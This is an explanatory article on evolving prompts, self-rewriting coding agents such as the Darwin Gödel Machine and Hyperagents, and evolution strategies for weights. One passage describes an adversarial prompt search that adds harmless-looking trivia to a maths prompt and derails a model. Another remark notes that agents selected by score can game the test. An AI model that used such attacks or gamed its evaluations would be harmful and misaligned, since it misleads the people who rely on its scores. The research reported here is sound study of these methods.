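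4. A model reads the current prompt, the traces and the feedback, and writes a new prompt for that module. Its instructions are to include any specialised facts about the task, because the assistant may not have them later, and any strategy that would work again.
5. GEPA runs the child on the same three tasks. If the child does no better than its parent, GEPA discards it. Otherwise the child joins the pool, with a record of its parentage, and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
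6. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

The prompts become much longer over a run. The module that writes the second search query started with a one-line prompt naming its inputs and output. After evolution with GPT-4.1 Mini, the prompt had a page of advice, including a warning not to paraphrase the original question. In one of its examples, the summary gives the population of a small civil parish but the question is about the wider region, so the module should search for the region's population, as in "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". The prompt therefore inherited both a general lesson and what looks like part of one training question.

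The second half of GEPA's name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to the way it picks parents. Suppose that three prompts have these invented scores on three validation tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Chance of being picked by roulette wheel | Chance of being picked by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 10 | 60 | 33% | 67% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 28% | 33% |
| C | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 39% | 0% |

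GEPA finds the leader on each task and picks a parent from among those leaders. A leads on two tasks and B on one, so A is twice as likely as B to become the parent. C leads on none, so it cannot become a parent, although a search that always bred from the best average would pick it every time. The rule keeps B available as a parent because, despite having the worst average, B contains something that works on task 3 and that the other two lack. If the budget ran out at this point, GEPA would still return C, because it makes the final choice by average.

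C is excluded partly because the example has only three tasks. The real validation sets had between 45 and 300, and a prompt that does well across that many tasks will usually have the top score on at least one. Many tasks are also scored only as right or wrong, so ties are common. A prompt that ties for the top score on some task stays eligible unless another prompt does at least as well on every task and better on at least one.

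Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA's rule for choosing parents by replacing it while keeping the rest of the system the same. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, breeding only from the candidate with the best average score raised the mean score by 6 points, keeping the top four candidates raised it by 5, and GEPA's rule raised it by 12. The same model wrote the edits in each case, so the choice of parents made a large difference even though the edits were intelligent. The test did not include independent sampling, so it doesn't show whether GEPA would beat it.

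### GEPA against reinforcement learning

The paper mainly compares GEPA, which changes prompts, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes weights. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times and makes the better attempts more likely. Both methods started from the same Qwen3 8B systems, and GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
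|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding articles to check a claim) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (obeying exact constraints on the answer) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA (keeping private details from an outside model) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
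| LiveBench-Math (mathematics) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

On average, GRPO raised the score from 45 to 49 and GEPA raised it to 55. GEPA found its best prompts before its budget ran out, and on IFBench it needed 678 rollouts, about a thirty-fifth as many as GRPO used.

More than nine-tenths of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On both tasks, its written feedback listed the documents that the system still had to find, whereas GRPO learned only from the score. GEPA's lead may therefore come more from detailed feedback than from an advantage of evolution over reinforcement learning. Across the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead was less than one point, and it scored six points below GRPO on AIME, a noisy test with 30 questions asked five times each. For most of the comparison, GRPO trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, but the gap was similar when it trained all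 the weights on a simplified version of HoVer.

GEPA raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a commercial model, from 53 to 65, while the best of the other prompt optimizers reached 59. GEPA's runs on all six tasks cost $86.

### A personality as a gene

In all of these systems, a designer's test decides which prompts survive. In *An Evolutionary Model of Personality Traits Related to Cooperative Behavior* (Suzuki and Arita, 2023), survival depends instead on the other members of the population. Each of the 30 agents has as its gene one sentence of about a dozen words describing a personality, such as "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals".

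The agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get $4 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but two players who keep cooperating earn four times as much as two who keep defecting.

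Suzuki and Arita gave each agent a gene, a sentence describing a personality. To turn it into behaviour, they told a small Llama 2 model to act as if it had that personality, described the last two rounds, and asked for its next move. Two players with two choices each over two rounds make 16 possible histories, and the model's 16 answers became the agent's fixed strategy, its phenotype. Every agent then played every other agent for 20 rounds, and agents reproduced in proportion to their average payoff. In 5% of births, the model slightly rephrased the parent's sentence to make it more cooperative or more selfish.

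In one run of 1,000 generations, cooperation fell to about 20% of moves and stayed there for about 300 generations. It later passed 70%, collapsed to about 10%, and rose again near the end. Agents with "thrill-seeker" in their gene had the highest average payoff, largely from exploiting cooperators. Agents described as "team-oriented" often cooperated with opponents who defected. But the gene "Cooperative Team Player with a Propensity for Selflessness" also ranked near the top, because its carriers reliably cooperated with one another.

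The model keeps genome and phenotype separate and shows that selection can act on a text through the behaviour it produces. It provides weaker evidence about what caused the swings, because Suzuki and Arita reported no runs without selection, and in a population of 30, chance alone can make a gene much more or less common. They also deliberately steered mutations towards selfishness or cooperation, so we would expect both kinds of personality to keep reappearing.

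Their follow-up, *Evolutionary ecology of words* (Suzuki and Arita, 2025), reduced the gene to an animal's name. When two agents met, a model judged which animal was stronger, and the winner's name replaced the loser's. In one long run, the most common species was at first the blue whale, then a poisonous frog, and finally a malaria parasite that made up as much as 60% of the population.

### Winners that look like nonsense

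Guo and colleagues listed human-readable prompts among the advantages of their method. But selection doesn't reward readability, and prompts can quickly become unreadable when a search doesn't rely on a model to write them.

In *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, presented at ICML, Wang, Hu and Bing (2025) evolved prompts only by deleting parts of them. The starting prompts consist of a few worked examples of the task. The genome is a string with one digit per token, where 1 keeps the token and 0 removes it. A mutation changes one to four of the 1s to 0s. The population starts as identical copies of the full prompt, and only new offspring compete for places in the next generation, which keeps an early high-scoring prompt from taking over the population.

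In a pilot study, a simpler search deleted one token at a time from the prompt "Let's work this out step by step to be sure we have the right ...". An older OpenAI model solved 81.5% of a set of arithmetic problems with the original prompt and 86.7% with the pruned version, "Let's work out step by step sure we right answer". The evolved prompts are even stranger, and Wang and colleagues call them "gibberish".

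They still worked well. On six classification tasks with Llama 3 8B, a prompt with one worked example per category averaged 69.6%. Evolution deleted about half of it and raised the average to 77.5%. In the same comparison, Promptbreeder reached 75.8% and EvoPrompt 73.6%. With four examples per category, pruning raised the average from 72.0% to 81.3%.

Wang and colleagues generated 1,000 pruned prompts by evolution and 1,000 by deleting tokens at random, and evolution found far more good ones. As the starting prompts became longer, the success rate of random search fell almost to zero relative to that of evolution. In the code experiments, by contrast, independent sampling from a model often did as well as evolution. Random deletion uses no knowledge of language, so finding good prompts depends more on selection.

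Most of the winning prompts kept the words that name the categories, such as "great" for a positive review, so they aren't complete nonsense. Removing those words made the pruned prompts slightly worse on average, and removing the whole answer part of each example usually made them much worse. Wang and colleagues could not explain why the other deletions help. They also found that the results depend on trivial details of layout. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, final accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 75.1% depending on the separators, spacing and signal words.

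A prompt can be easy to read and still have effects that a reader would not predict. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for harmless-looking additions that would make a model fail. The winning prompt was an ordinary instruction for competition maths with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins added. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy from 76% to 10%, because the model ended most of its answers with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

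### How far the analogy goes

A prompt works much like a genome. It is stored information that a system copies and varies, a model turns it into behaviour, and selection acts on that behaviour. As with genes, small changes can greatly alter behaviour, and even large ones may have no effect. The same prompt can also produce different behaviour from one run to the next, because models usually generate text partly at random.

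The parallel is weaker for position. Genes have fixed places on a chromosome, so an offspring can receive one parent's version of a gene in place of the other's. Instructions have no fixed place in a prompt, and the third sentence of one prompt may say the same thing as the first sentence of another. A program that swapped the second halves of two prompts would often produce contradictions or repetition. Language model crossover and EvoPrompt avoid this by using the model to match corresponding parts.

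Designers can supply positions, however. Wang and colleagues did so by giving every token a digit, but this meant that no new word could ever be added. GEPA's modules play a similar role. An optional operator merges two candidates that share an ancestor, have both improved on it, and have changed different modules. The offspring takes each changed module from the parent that changed it. Merging raised the average score with GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered it with Qwen3 8B from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, which they had not tuned separately for each model.

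Edits to prompts are also directed, whereas biological mutations occur whether or not they would help. GEPA bases its edits on a diagnosis of what went wrong, and lessons from an individual's own experience pass directly into its offspring's genome, which is Lamarckian inheritance. Directed edits leave less for selection to explain, but selection still explains a good deal of GEPA's improvement, since changing only how parents were chosen doubled the gain.

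The most serious difference is that a prompt doesn't carry the machinery that interprets it. An organism passes on its genes along with a cell that can read them, but a prompt's descendants can end up on a completely different model. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts on Qwen3 8B and then ran them on GPT-4.1 Mini. These prompts raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The benefit varied by task, with the Qwen3 prompts gaining 28 of the possible 31 points on HotpotQA but only 1 of 6 on LiveBench-Math. Plain advice about what to search for seems useful to any competent model, while whatever helped Qwen3 with maths was mostly specific to Qwen3.

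A prompt's fitness therefore depends on both its text and the model that runs it. If a company replaces the model behind a service, every prompt that its customers have evolved may get a new phenotype at once, without any mutation in the text.

### Do merged prompts inherit from both parents?

When a model rewrites two prompts into one, the offspring may contain phrases from both and still not behave like either. *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2026) measures inheritance in behaviour rather than wording.

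Chong and colleagues used copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite that differed only in their prompts. The agents negotiated over a patent, a territory and a staffing decision, each of which had to go entirely to one side. Twelve short seed prompts described negotiating styles such as the hard-liner, the trader and the conceder. To measure an agent's behaviour, the researchers ran it through eight scripted situations many times and recorded how often it claimed each item and how often it accepted the offer.

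Every merge has a recipient, which is the prompt to be changed, and a donor, whose behaviour the child should partly take on. The child's position between them is

s = (child − recipient) · (donor − recipient) / |donor − recipient|²

where each term is a list of those frequencies. A child with s = 0 behaves like the recipient as far as this comparison goes, and a child with s = 1 has moved all the way to the donor. In the simplest case, with only one frequency, suppose that the recipient claims the patent 40% of the time and the donor 90%. A child that claims it 55% of the time has an s of 0.3.

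A high s can be misleading, because paraphrasing a prompt also changes behaviour. When Chong and colleagues had the model rewrite the recipient without showing it the donor, the typical child still ended up 0.39 of the way towards that donor. This may be because rewriting makes unusual prompts more ordinary, and therefore closer to most others. Chong and colleagues therefore compared each child with a second child, made by the same operator with instructions to take nothing from the donor. Only the movement beyond that second child counts as inheritance.

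The experiment tested four operators on 16 pairs of prompts. The results below are for merges with a requested donor share of 30%. To pass, an operator needed a movement of at least 0.15 at the lower end of its margin of error, both in the first measurement of the children and in a second measurement of the same children.

| Operator | What it does | Median movement towards the donor | Lower bounds | Verdict |
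|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewrite | The model writes a whole new prompt | 0.10 | 0.05 and 0.06 | Fails |
| Constrained rewrite | The model replaces part of the recipient and keeps the rest word for word | 0.40 | 0.23 and 0.21 | Passes |
| Tactic append | The model sums up the donor's behaviour in short rules, which go at the end of the recipient | 0.33 | 0.21 and 0.19 | Passes |
| Template append | The donor's own replies go at the end of the recipient | 0.35 | 0.17 and 0.11 | Undecided |

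Free rewriting transmitted about a third of what it should have. The operators that passed kept all or most of the recipient's text and added something from the donor, but they didn't control the amount very well. Tactic append moved children equally far whether the request was for 15% or 30% of the donor.

Chong and colleagues then ran evolution for 40 generations with three of the operators, three times each. Twelve prompts competed with each other, and a fixed panel of six original prompts provided an independent measure of progress. The average score against the panel rose with every operator. Because selection can raise the average simply by removing the weakest original prompts, they counted a run as progress only if its final average beat the best original prompt, which scored 0.771. All six runs with the two append operators met this standard, with final averages between 0.818 and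 0.858. The three runs with free rewriting did not, as their average rose from 0.66 to 0.74. In a sample of children from those three runs, the median movement towards the donor was zero.

Chong and colleagues suggest that prompts produced by EvoPrompt, Promptbreeder and language model crossover may not reliably inherit their parents' behaviour either, because these methods also have a model write complete new prompts. If so, choosing better parents would do little to improve the offspring, and the improvement would come from generating new variants and discarding the bad ones. Li found that a language model did worse when asked to combine equations than when asked for new ones, which is consistent with this.

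However, the extension to those systems is only a conjecture. In the negotiation experiments, the merging model received only three of the donor's replies and not its prompt, while EvoPrompt's crossover uses the full text of both parents. Chong and colleagues did not test the operators of EvoPrompt or Promptbreeder, and all their measurements come from one small model and one game. The doubt applies less to GEPA, which usually edits a single parent and, when it merges, copies whole modules unchanged.

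The operators that passed on behaviour most faithfully also left the least variation for selection. When an append operator takes nothing from the donor, it returns an exact copy of the recipient, and these copies accumulated. By generation 40, between five and ten of the twelve prompts in each append run were duplicates of another, compared with one to three under free rewriting.

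## How do agents that rewrite their own code form lineages?

An agent's scaffold consists of a prompt and ordinary code, such as the tools the model can call and the rules for when to retry or stop. A coding agent edits code files, so it can also edit the code in its own scaffold.

The underlying model stays fixed, but the agent can change its own tools. For example, if its only editing tool overwrites whole files, the agent can add one that replaces single passages, and the same model will probably solve more programming problems.

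In AlphaEvolve, a separate system edits the candidate programs, which perform other tasks such as packing circles. By contrast, an agent that edits its own code produces a child that can do the next round of editing. The variation operator is then part of the genome, so offspring inherit their parent's way of making changes, much as individuals in Promptbreeder inherit a mutation-prompt.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

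The forerunner of self-rewriting agents was Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), which Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Jeff Clune introduced in 2024. In ADAS, a "meta agent" writes a new agent as code, tests it on a benchmark, and uses the result to write the next one. Nothing in the loop edits the meta agent, so only the agents it writes can improve from one generation to the next.

The same three researchers and two others removed this restriction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, later presented at ICLR 2026, describe a coding agent that modifies itself. The name refers to a theoretical program that Jürgen Schmidhuber described in *Goedel Machines* (2003), which changes its own code only after it has proved that the change will serve its goal. Such proofs are out of reach for real agents. For example, a new testing tool may help one model and confuse another.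 The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tries each change out instead:

1. It draws a parent from an archive. At first the archive holds a single simple agent with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and overwriting files.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task that the parent failed, including the hidden tests. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
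3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + n)

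Here α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its children that can edit code. Suppose the archive holds two agents. Agent A solves 50% of its tasks and has four such children, so its weight is 0.5 × 1/5 = 0.10. Agent B solves 30% and has no children, so its weight is 0.12 × 1 = 0.12. B therefore has a 54% chance of being the next parent. If neither had children, A's chance would be 81%. Once B has one child that can edit code, its weight halves and A's chance rises to 63%. Strong agents therefore continue to be selected without dominating, and every agent keeps some chance of selection unless it solves every task.

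### What the self-edits achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made all the self-edits. The best agent on SWE-bench solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the starting agent. On Polyglot, the share solved rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The full-benchmark result is more reliable, because an agent picked for its score on 50 tasks will usually have been a little lucky on them.

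The descendants could view files by line range and replace individual passages. They also made several attempts at each task and had a model choose the best one. The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have lost that lineage.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure coding ability after an audit found that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of its tests rejected correct solutions. The audit's findings cast more doubt on the 50% score than on the 30-point gain, because the starting agent and its descendants used the same model and were scored on the same faulty tests. The gain on Polyglot, which Zhang and colleagues thought less likely to be in the training data, is further evidence that the scaffold improved. But selection depends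 only on the score, which agents can also raise by gaming the test.

To find out which parts of the system mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

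There was almost no progress without the archive, while removing self-modification did less harm. When the starting agent made all the edits, as in ADAS, the best score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system. The difference is evidence that better coding agents also make better edits. In addition, 51% of the full system's children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent did the editing.

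In these comparisons, each version ran for the same number of iterations, but the budgets differed. A run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run with the fixed editor or without the archive cost about $10,000. With another $12,000, the fixed editor might have closed some of the gap, although its progress had already slowed. On Polyglot, three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is probably not due to chance.

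Zhang and colleagues also swapped in other models after evolution. The SWE-bench agent solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent with the same model. They conclude that the improvements generalise across models, but their Polyglot results don't support this. An evolved scaffold, like an evolved prompt, can depend on the model it evolved with. The Polyglot agent evolved with o3-mini solving the tasks, and its lead over the starting agent was small with both Claude 3.5 Sonnet (33.3% to 32.0%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (36.8% to 35.6%).

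### When strong agents have weak descendants

The DGM favours parents with high scores on the assumption that agents good at coding are also good at improving themselves. But a benchmark measures how well an agent solves other people's programming problems. An agent might score well because of a shortcut that its descendants can't build on, or badly because its useful new tool still has a bug.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score was only weakly correlated with how well its descendants did. They propose judging an agent by its clade, a term that the biologist Julian Huxley used for an ancestor together with all its descendants. An agent's "clade metaproductivity" is the score that we should expect from the best member of its clade by the end of the search:

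CMP(a) = E[max U(a′)]

where U is an agent's score and a′ ranges over the members of the clade. Nobody can know this in advance, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) estimates it by pooling the tests that the clade has taken so far and calculating the share passed. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Agent | Own tests passed | Tests passed by its two children | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
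| A | 30 of 60 (50%) | 24 of 60 and 24 of 60 | 78 of 180 (43%) |
| B | 24 of 60 (40%) | 33 of 60 and 36 of 60 | 93 of 180 (52%) |

The DGM's rule would pick A about 65% of the time, because both agents have two children and A has the higher score. HGM would usually pick B, whose children have improved on it.

The estimate averages over the whole clade, but the quantity of interest is how well the clade's best member performs. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this by running more tests on agents that are doing well, which gives those agents more weight in the average. The estimate also doesn't help with a new agent, which has no descendants and is therefore the only member of its clade.

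HGM picks parents by Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options. It draws a success rate for each agent at random from the range that its clade's results allow, and picks the agent with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range, so HGM sometimes picks its agent. The draws become less random as the budget runs out. HGM also separates testing from reproduction. The DGM tests every working child on a whole batch of tasks, while HGM gives one task to one agent at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing. At the end, HGM returns the agent with the highest success rate on a pessimistic estimate, so an agent that passed three out of three tests can lose to one that passed 50 out of 60.

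Wang and colleagues prove that a system that knew the true clade metaproductivity could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The proof assumes that searching for proofs uses no resources, that every self-modification uses the same amount, and that only the final agent's score matters. It justifies trying to estimate clade metaproductivity, but doesn't establish how accurate the pooled average is as an estimate.

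In experiments, HGM's estimate tracked descendants' success better than the measures used by the DGM and by SICA, another self-editing coding agent. HGM found better agents than either system on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and used 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours on SWE-bench Verified. SICA ran into repeated errors after 45% of its budget on SWE-bench Verified, so the comparison with SICA on that benchmark shows little. One agent that HGM evolved with GPT-5 mini and then ran on GPT-5 matched the best officially checked human-designed agents on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark.

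### Editing the procedure that makes the edits

The DGM can't change everything about how it improves itself. People wrote the instructions o1 follows to diagnose a failure, and no agent can edit them. The system also relies on coding being both the task and the means of self-improvement. An agent that evolved to write better poetry would not become better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work that gets scored, and the meta agent edits the whole program, including itself. The meta agent can read the archive and all past results, and it chooses what to change. In the main experiments, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

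On Polyglot, this system improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, roughly as much as the DGM had. The more informative tests were on two other kinds of task, which the system worked on together for 100 iterations. In paper review, the agent reads a machine-learning paper and predicts whether a conference accepted it. In robotics, it writes a reward function, which scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour during training. The agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would make the robot raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs:

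| Version | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The rise from 0 to 0.710 makes the progress in paper review look larger than it was. The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, and a coin toss in the right format would score 0.5. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was also not statistically significant, but the full system did at least about as well without anyone adapting it. In robotics, it nearly always found rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted DGM often ended up with rewards that only made the robot stand tall.

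The meta agents changed how they worked. One wrote a module that recorded every generation's scores and calculated whether they were improving. The agents also added a memory for diagnoses and plans. In one entry, the agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate at paper review but rejected too many papers, while generation 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine the two in a later version. Later generations inherited these notes along with the code.

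### Forecasting an edit before testing it

Testing a child takes a lot of compute, and most of these systems can judge an edit only after the test. In *Predict Before You Modify* (October 2026), Xie, Xu and Jiang added a forecaster to hyperagents. After the meta agent drafts an edit, the forecaster predicts how the child would do on each task. If the predicted score is below the parent's actual score, the meta agent sees the forecast and may revise the draft once. The system then tests the child regardless of the forecast.

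The forecaster is also a program that evolves, but it is selected for how well it predicts. Every five generations, the meta agent writes a new version, which replaces the old one only if it better predicts the next five edits. This prevents a forecaster from being kept just because it happened to be paired with a good agent.

Xie and colleagues compared the two systems over five runs of 40 generations. Their main measure takes the best score found so far at each generation and averages it across generations, so a system scores higher if it finds good agents early.

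- In coding, the forecaster raised this measure from 0.210 to 0.306, or by 46%. On 166 tasks that played no part in evolution, the final agents gained 13.3 percentage points over the starting agent, compared with 5.4 points for ordinary hyperagents.
- In paper review, the measure rose by 5.9%. Robotics also improved, and the combined measure for the two rose by 3.9%.
- In grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, final accuracy was 4 points higher than for ordinary hyperagents. It was another 4 points higher when the forecaster had already evolved on paper review and robotics.

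The advantage in coding shrank from 46% to 11% when both systems had the same number of tokens, as did evolution's advantage over sampling in the comparisons by Oved and colleagues. An advantage remained in every domain. In coding, the system with forecasts also beat a version in which the meta agent revised every draft without one, so the forecasts did more than prompt a second look at each draft. The forecaster itself improved less steadily, with new versions predicting better than the old ones in 19 of 28 comparisons.

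### Evolving research code

Other systems apply the same methods to the code of machine-learning experiments. They build on AutoResearch, which Andrej Karpathy released in 2026. In AutoResearch, one agent edits the script that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. Like SimpleEvol, AutoResearch follows a single line of descent.

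Jeddi, Le and colleagues (2026), in *GEAR*, replaced the single line with a small population. One place goes to the script with the best result, one to a script that needs little memory, and one to a script that takes a different approach from the rest. For crossover, the agent starts from one parent's code and transplants a single idea from another. Like HGM, GEAR judges parents partly by their offspring. The main part of a script's score is

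ḡ + β√(log(N + 2) / (n + 1))

where ḡ is the average improvement of its children over it, n is the number of times it has been a parent, N is the total for the whole population, and β is a constant. The second term favours scripts that have had few chances.

Jeddi and colleagues tested three versions: one describes these rules to the agent in words, one enforces them in code, and one lets the agent rewrite that code. All three beat AutoResearch over 100 experiments with the same computing budget. AutoResearch soon stopped improving, and the version with editable rules began to outperform the others after about 25 experiments. These results come from only one small training task. ASI-Evolve, another system from 2026, also evolves research code.

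GEAR improves a model's training, but the improved model never writes the edits. Claude Opus 4.7 writes them all, and the small models it trains could not take over that job. Only the editable search rules can affect how later edits are made.

### Does the improvement compound?

Descendants in all these systems keep much of what their ancestors added, so gains accumulate. For gains to compound, each would also have to make the next ones larger or easier to achieve. Wu, Xu and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey preprint *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (September 2026), writing that repeated optimization does not in itself establish recursive improvement.

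The most direct test comes from *Hyperagents*. Zhang and colleagues took meta agents that had evolved on paper review and robotics, prevented further changes to them, and gave them 50 iterations to produce agents that grade olympiad mathematics. The best graders reached a median accuracy of 0.630, while the original meta agent's best graders stayed at 0. To see which half of the program was responsible, they also transferred the meta agent and the task agent separately. The evolved meta agent with an untrained task agent reached 0.620, while the evolved task agent with the original meta agent reached only 0.100. So the meta agents had learned something about improving agents that carried over to a new subject.

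It is less clear how much the meta agents had learned. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, and random guesses among the four possible grades would be right a quarter of the time. A meta agent that had learned only to check for formatting faults would therefore still raise the score a lot.

A longer experiment found a much smaller benefit. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system on mathematics grading for 200 iterations, with the meta agents free to change. It reached 0.640 when it started from evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The inherited methods helped early in the search, but with enough iterations a new lineage nearly caught up. If improvement compounded strongly, we would expect the gap to widen.

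Zhang and colleagues point out that scores near a ceiling are harder to raise, so this experiment may understate the benefit. Even so, they say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that some systems across the field have become better at producing their next updates in limited settings, but that none has been shown to reliably accelerate its own improvement.

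One likely reason is that the self-editing agents all depend on a model they can't change. A better scaffold lets the model use more of its ability, which leaves less for further edits to gain. The DGM's designers suggest letting agents rewrite the scripts that train their own models, but left this for later because of the computing it would take.

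## How are a model's weights evolved?

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its relatives changed everything around the model but left its weights fixed. Evolution can also change the weights. A language model can't suggest useful edits to them, because there is no way to tell from a list of billions of numbers which ones to change. The variation therefore has to be random, as it was before 2022.

### One step of an evolution strategy

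Evolution strategies come from the German school of Rechenberg and Schwefel. The modern version makes many noisy copies of the current weights, scores each copy on the task, and moves the weights towards the copies that scored well. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, write the update as

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> + α × (1/(nσ)) × Σ F<sub>i</sub>ε<sub>i</sub>

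Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the list of weights at step t, and n is the number of noisy copies. Each ε<sub>i</sub> is a list of random numbers, one per weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The constant σ sets the size of the noise, so copy i has the weights θ<sub>t</sub> + σε<sub>i</sub>. F<sub>i</sub> is that copy's score, and α, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move.

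Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 2.00, with σ = 0.1 and four copies. The numbers are invented:

| Noise (ε) | Copy's weight | Score (F) | F × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.14 | 62 | 86.8 |
| −1.4 | 1.86 | 48 | −67.2 |
| 0.2 | 2.02 | 56 | 11.2 |
| −0.2 | 1.98 | 54 | −10.8 |

The last column adds up to 20. Dividing by nσ = 0.4 gives 50, an estimate of the slope, which is the rate at which the score rises with the weight. With α = 0.001, the weight rises by 0.05 to 2.05. The estimate is exact in this example, where adding 0.14 to the weight adds 7 points to the score, but four random draws would usually give a worse estimate.

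None of the four copies survives, and the next generation starts from one new parent to which every copy has contributed. Before combining the copies, programs usually subtract the average score (55 here) from each copy's score, so that below-average copies push the weight away from their own values. In this respect an evolution strategy is closer to measuring a slope than to breeding, because no organism inherits the opposite of an unsuccessful parent's traits.

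### Evolution strategies and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA, rely on the model choosing its tokens partly at random. The training program works backwards through the network from the output, using backpropagation, to find out how each weight affected those choices. This produces a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every weight.

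| | Evolution strategies | Gradient-based reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Where the randomness enters | In the weights, once per copy | In the answer, at every token |
| What gets the credit | All of a copy's noise, according to the copy's score | The tokens of an answer, according to its score, and through them the individual weights |
| What the computer stores besides the model | A score and a random seed per copy, and the noise for one layer | The network's intermediate results, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages |
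| What makes the estimate noisier | More weights | Longer answers |

The method needs little storage because a random number generator always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. *DART-ES* (2026), a variant, adds noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the altered model, and then recreates the noise from the seed to subtract it. Computers that share their seeds only have to send each other scores. Salimans and colleagues estimate that avoiding backpropagation also reduces the computation for each attempt by about two-thirds.

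The last row of the table matters most when choosing between the methods. A gradient estimate in reinforcement learning includes a random term for every action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy draws its noise only once per attempt, however long it lasts. Salimans and colleagues tested this on the game Pong by having the agent act every one, two, three or four frames. Learning took around 100 updates in each case.

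### From games to billions of weights

Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used an evolution strategy to train small networks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. They compared it with A3C, a reinforcement learning method, on 51 games. The evolution strategy used about the same amount of computation as A3C but roughly three times as many frames of play, and it did better on 23 games and worse on 28. Its main advantage was that it ran much faster when spread across many processors. Teaching a simulated humanoid to walk took 11 hours on one 18-core machine and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

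Few people expected this to work for much larger networks, because an evolution strategy estimates the slope by trying random directions, and in theory the number of steps it needs can grow in proportion to the number of weights. Salimans and colleagues replied that the number of steps depends on the difficulty of the problem, which can stay the same as the network grows. For example, duplicating every input to a simple model doubles its weights but makes the problem no harder. Even so, later work stayed at a few million weights, while language models grew to billions.

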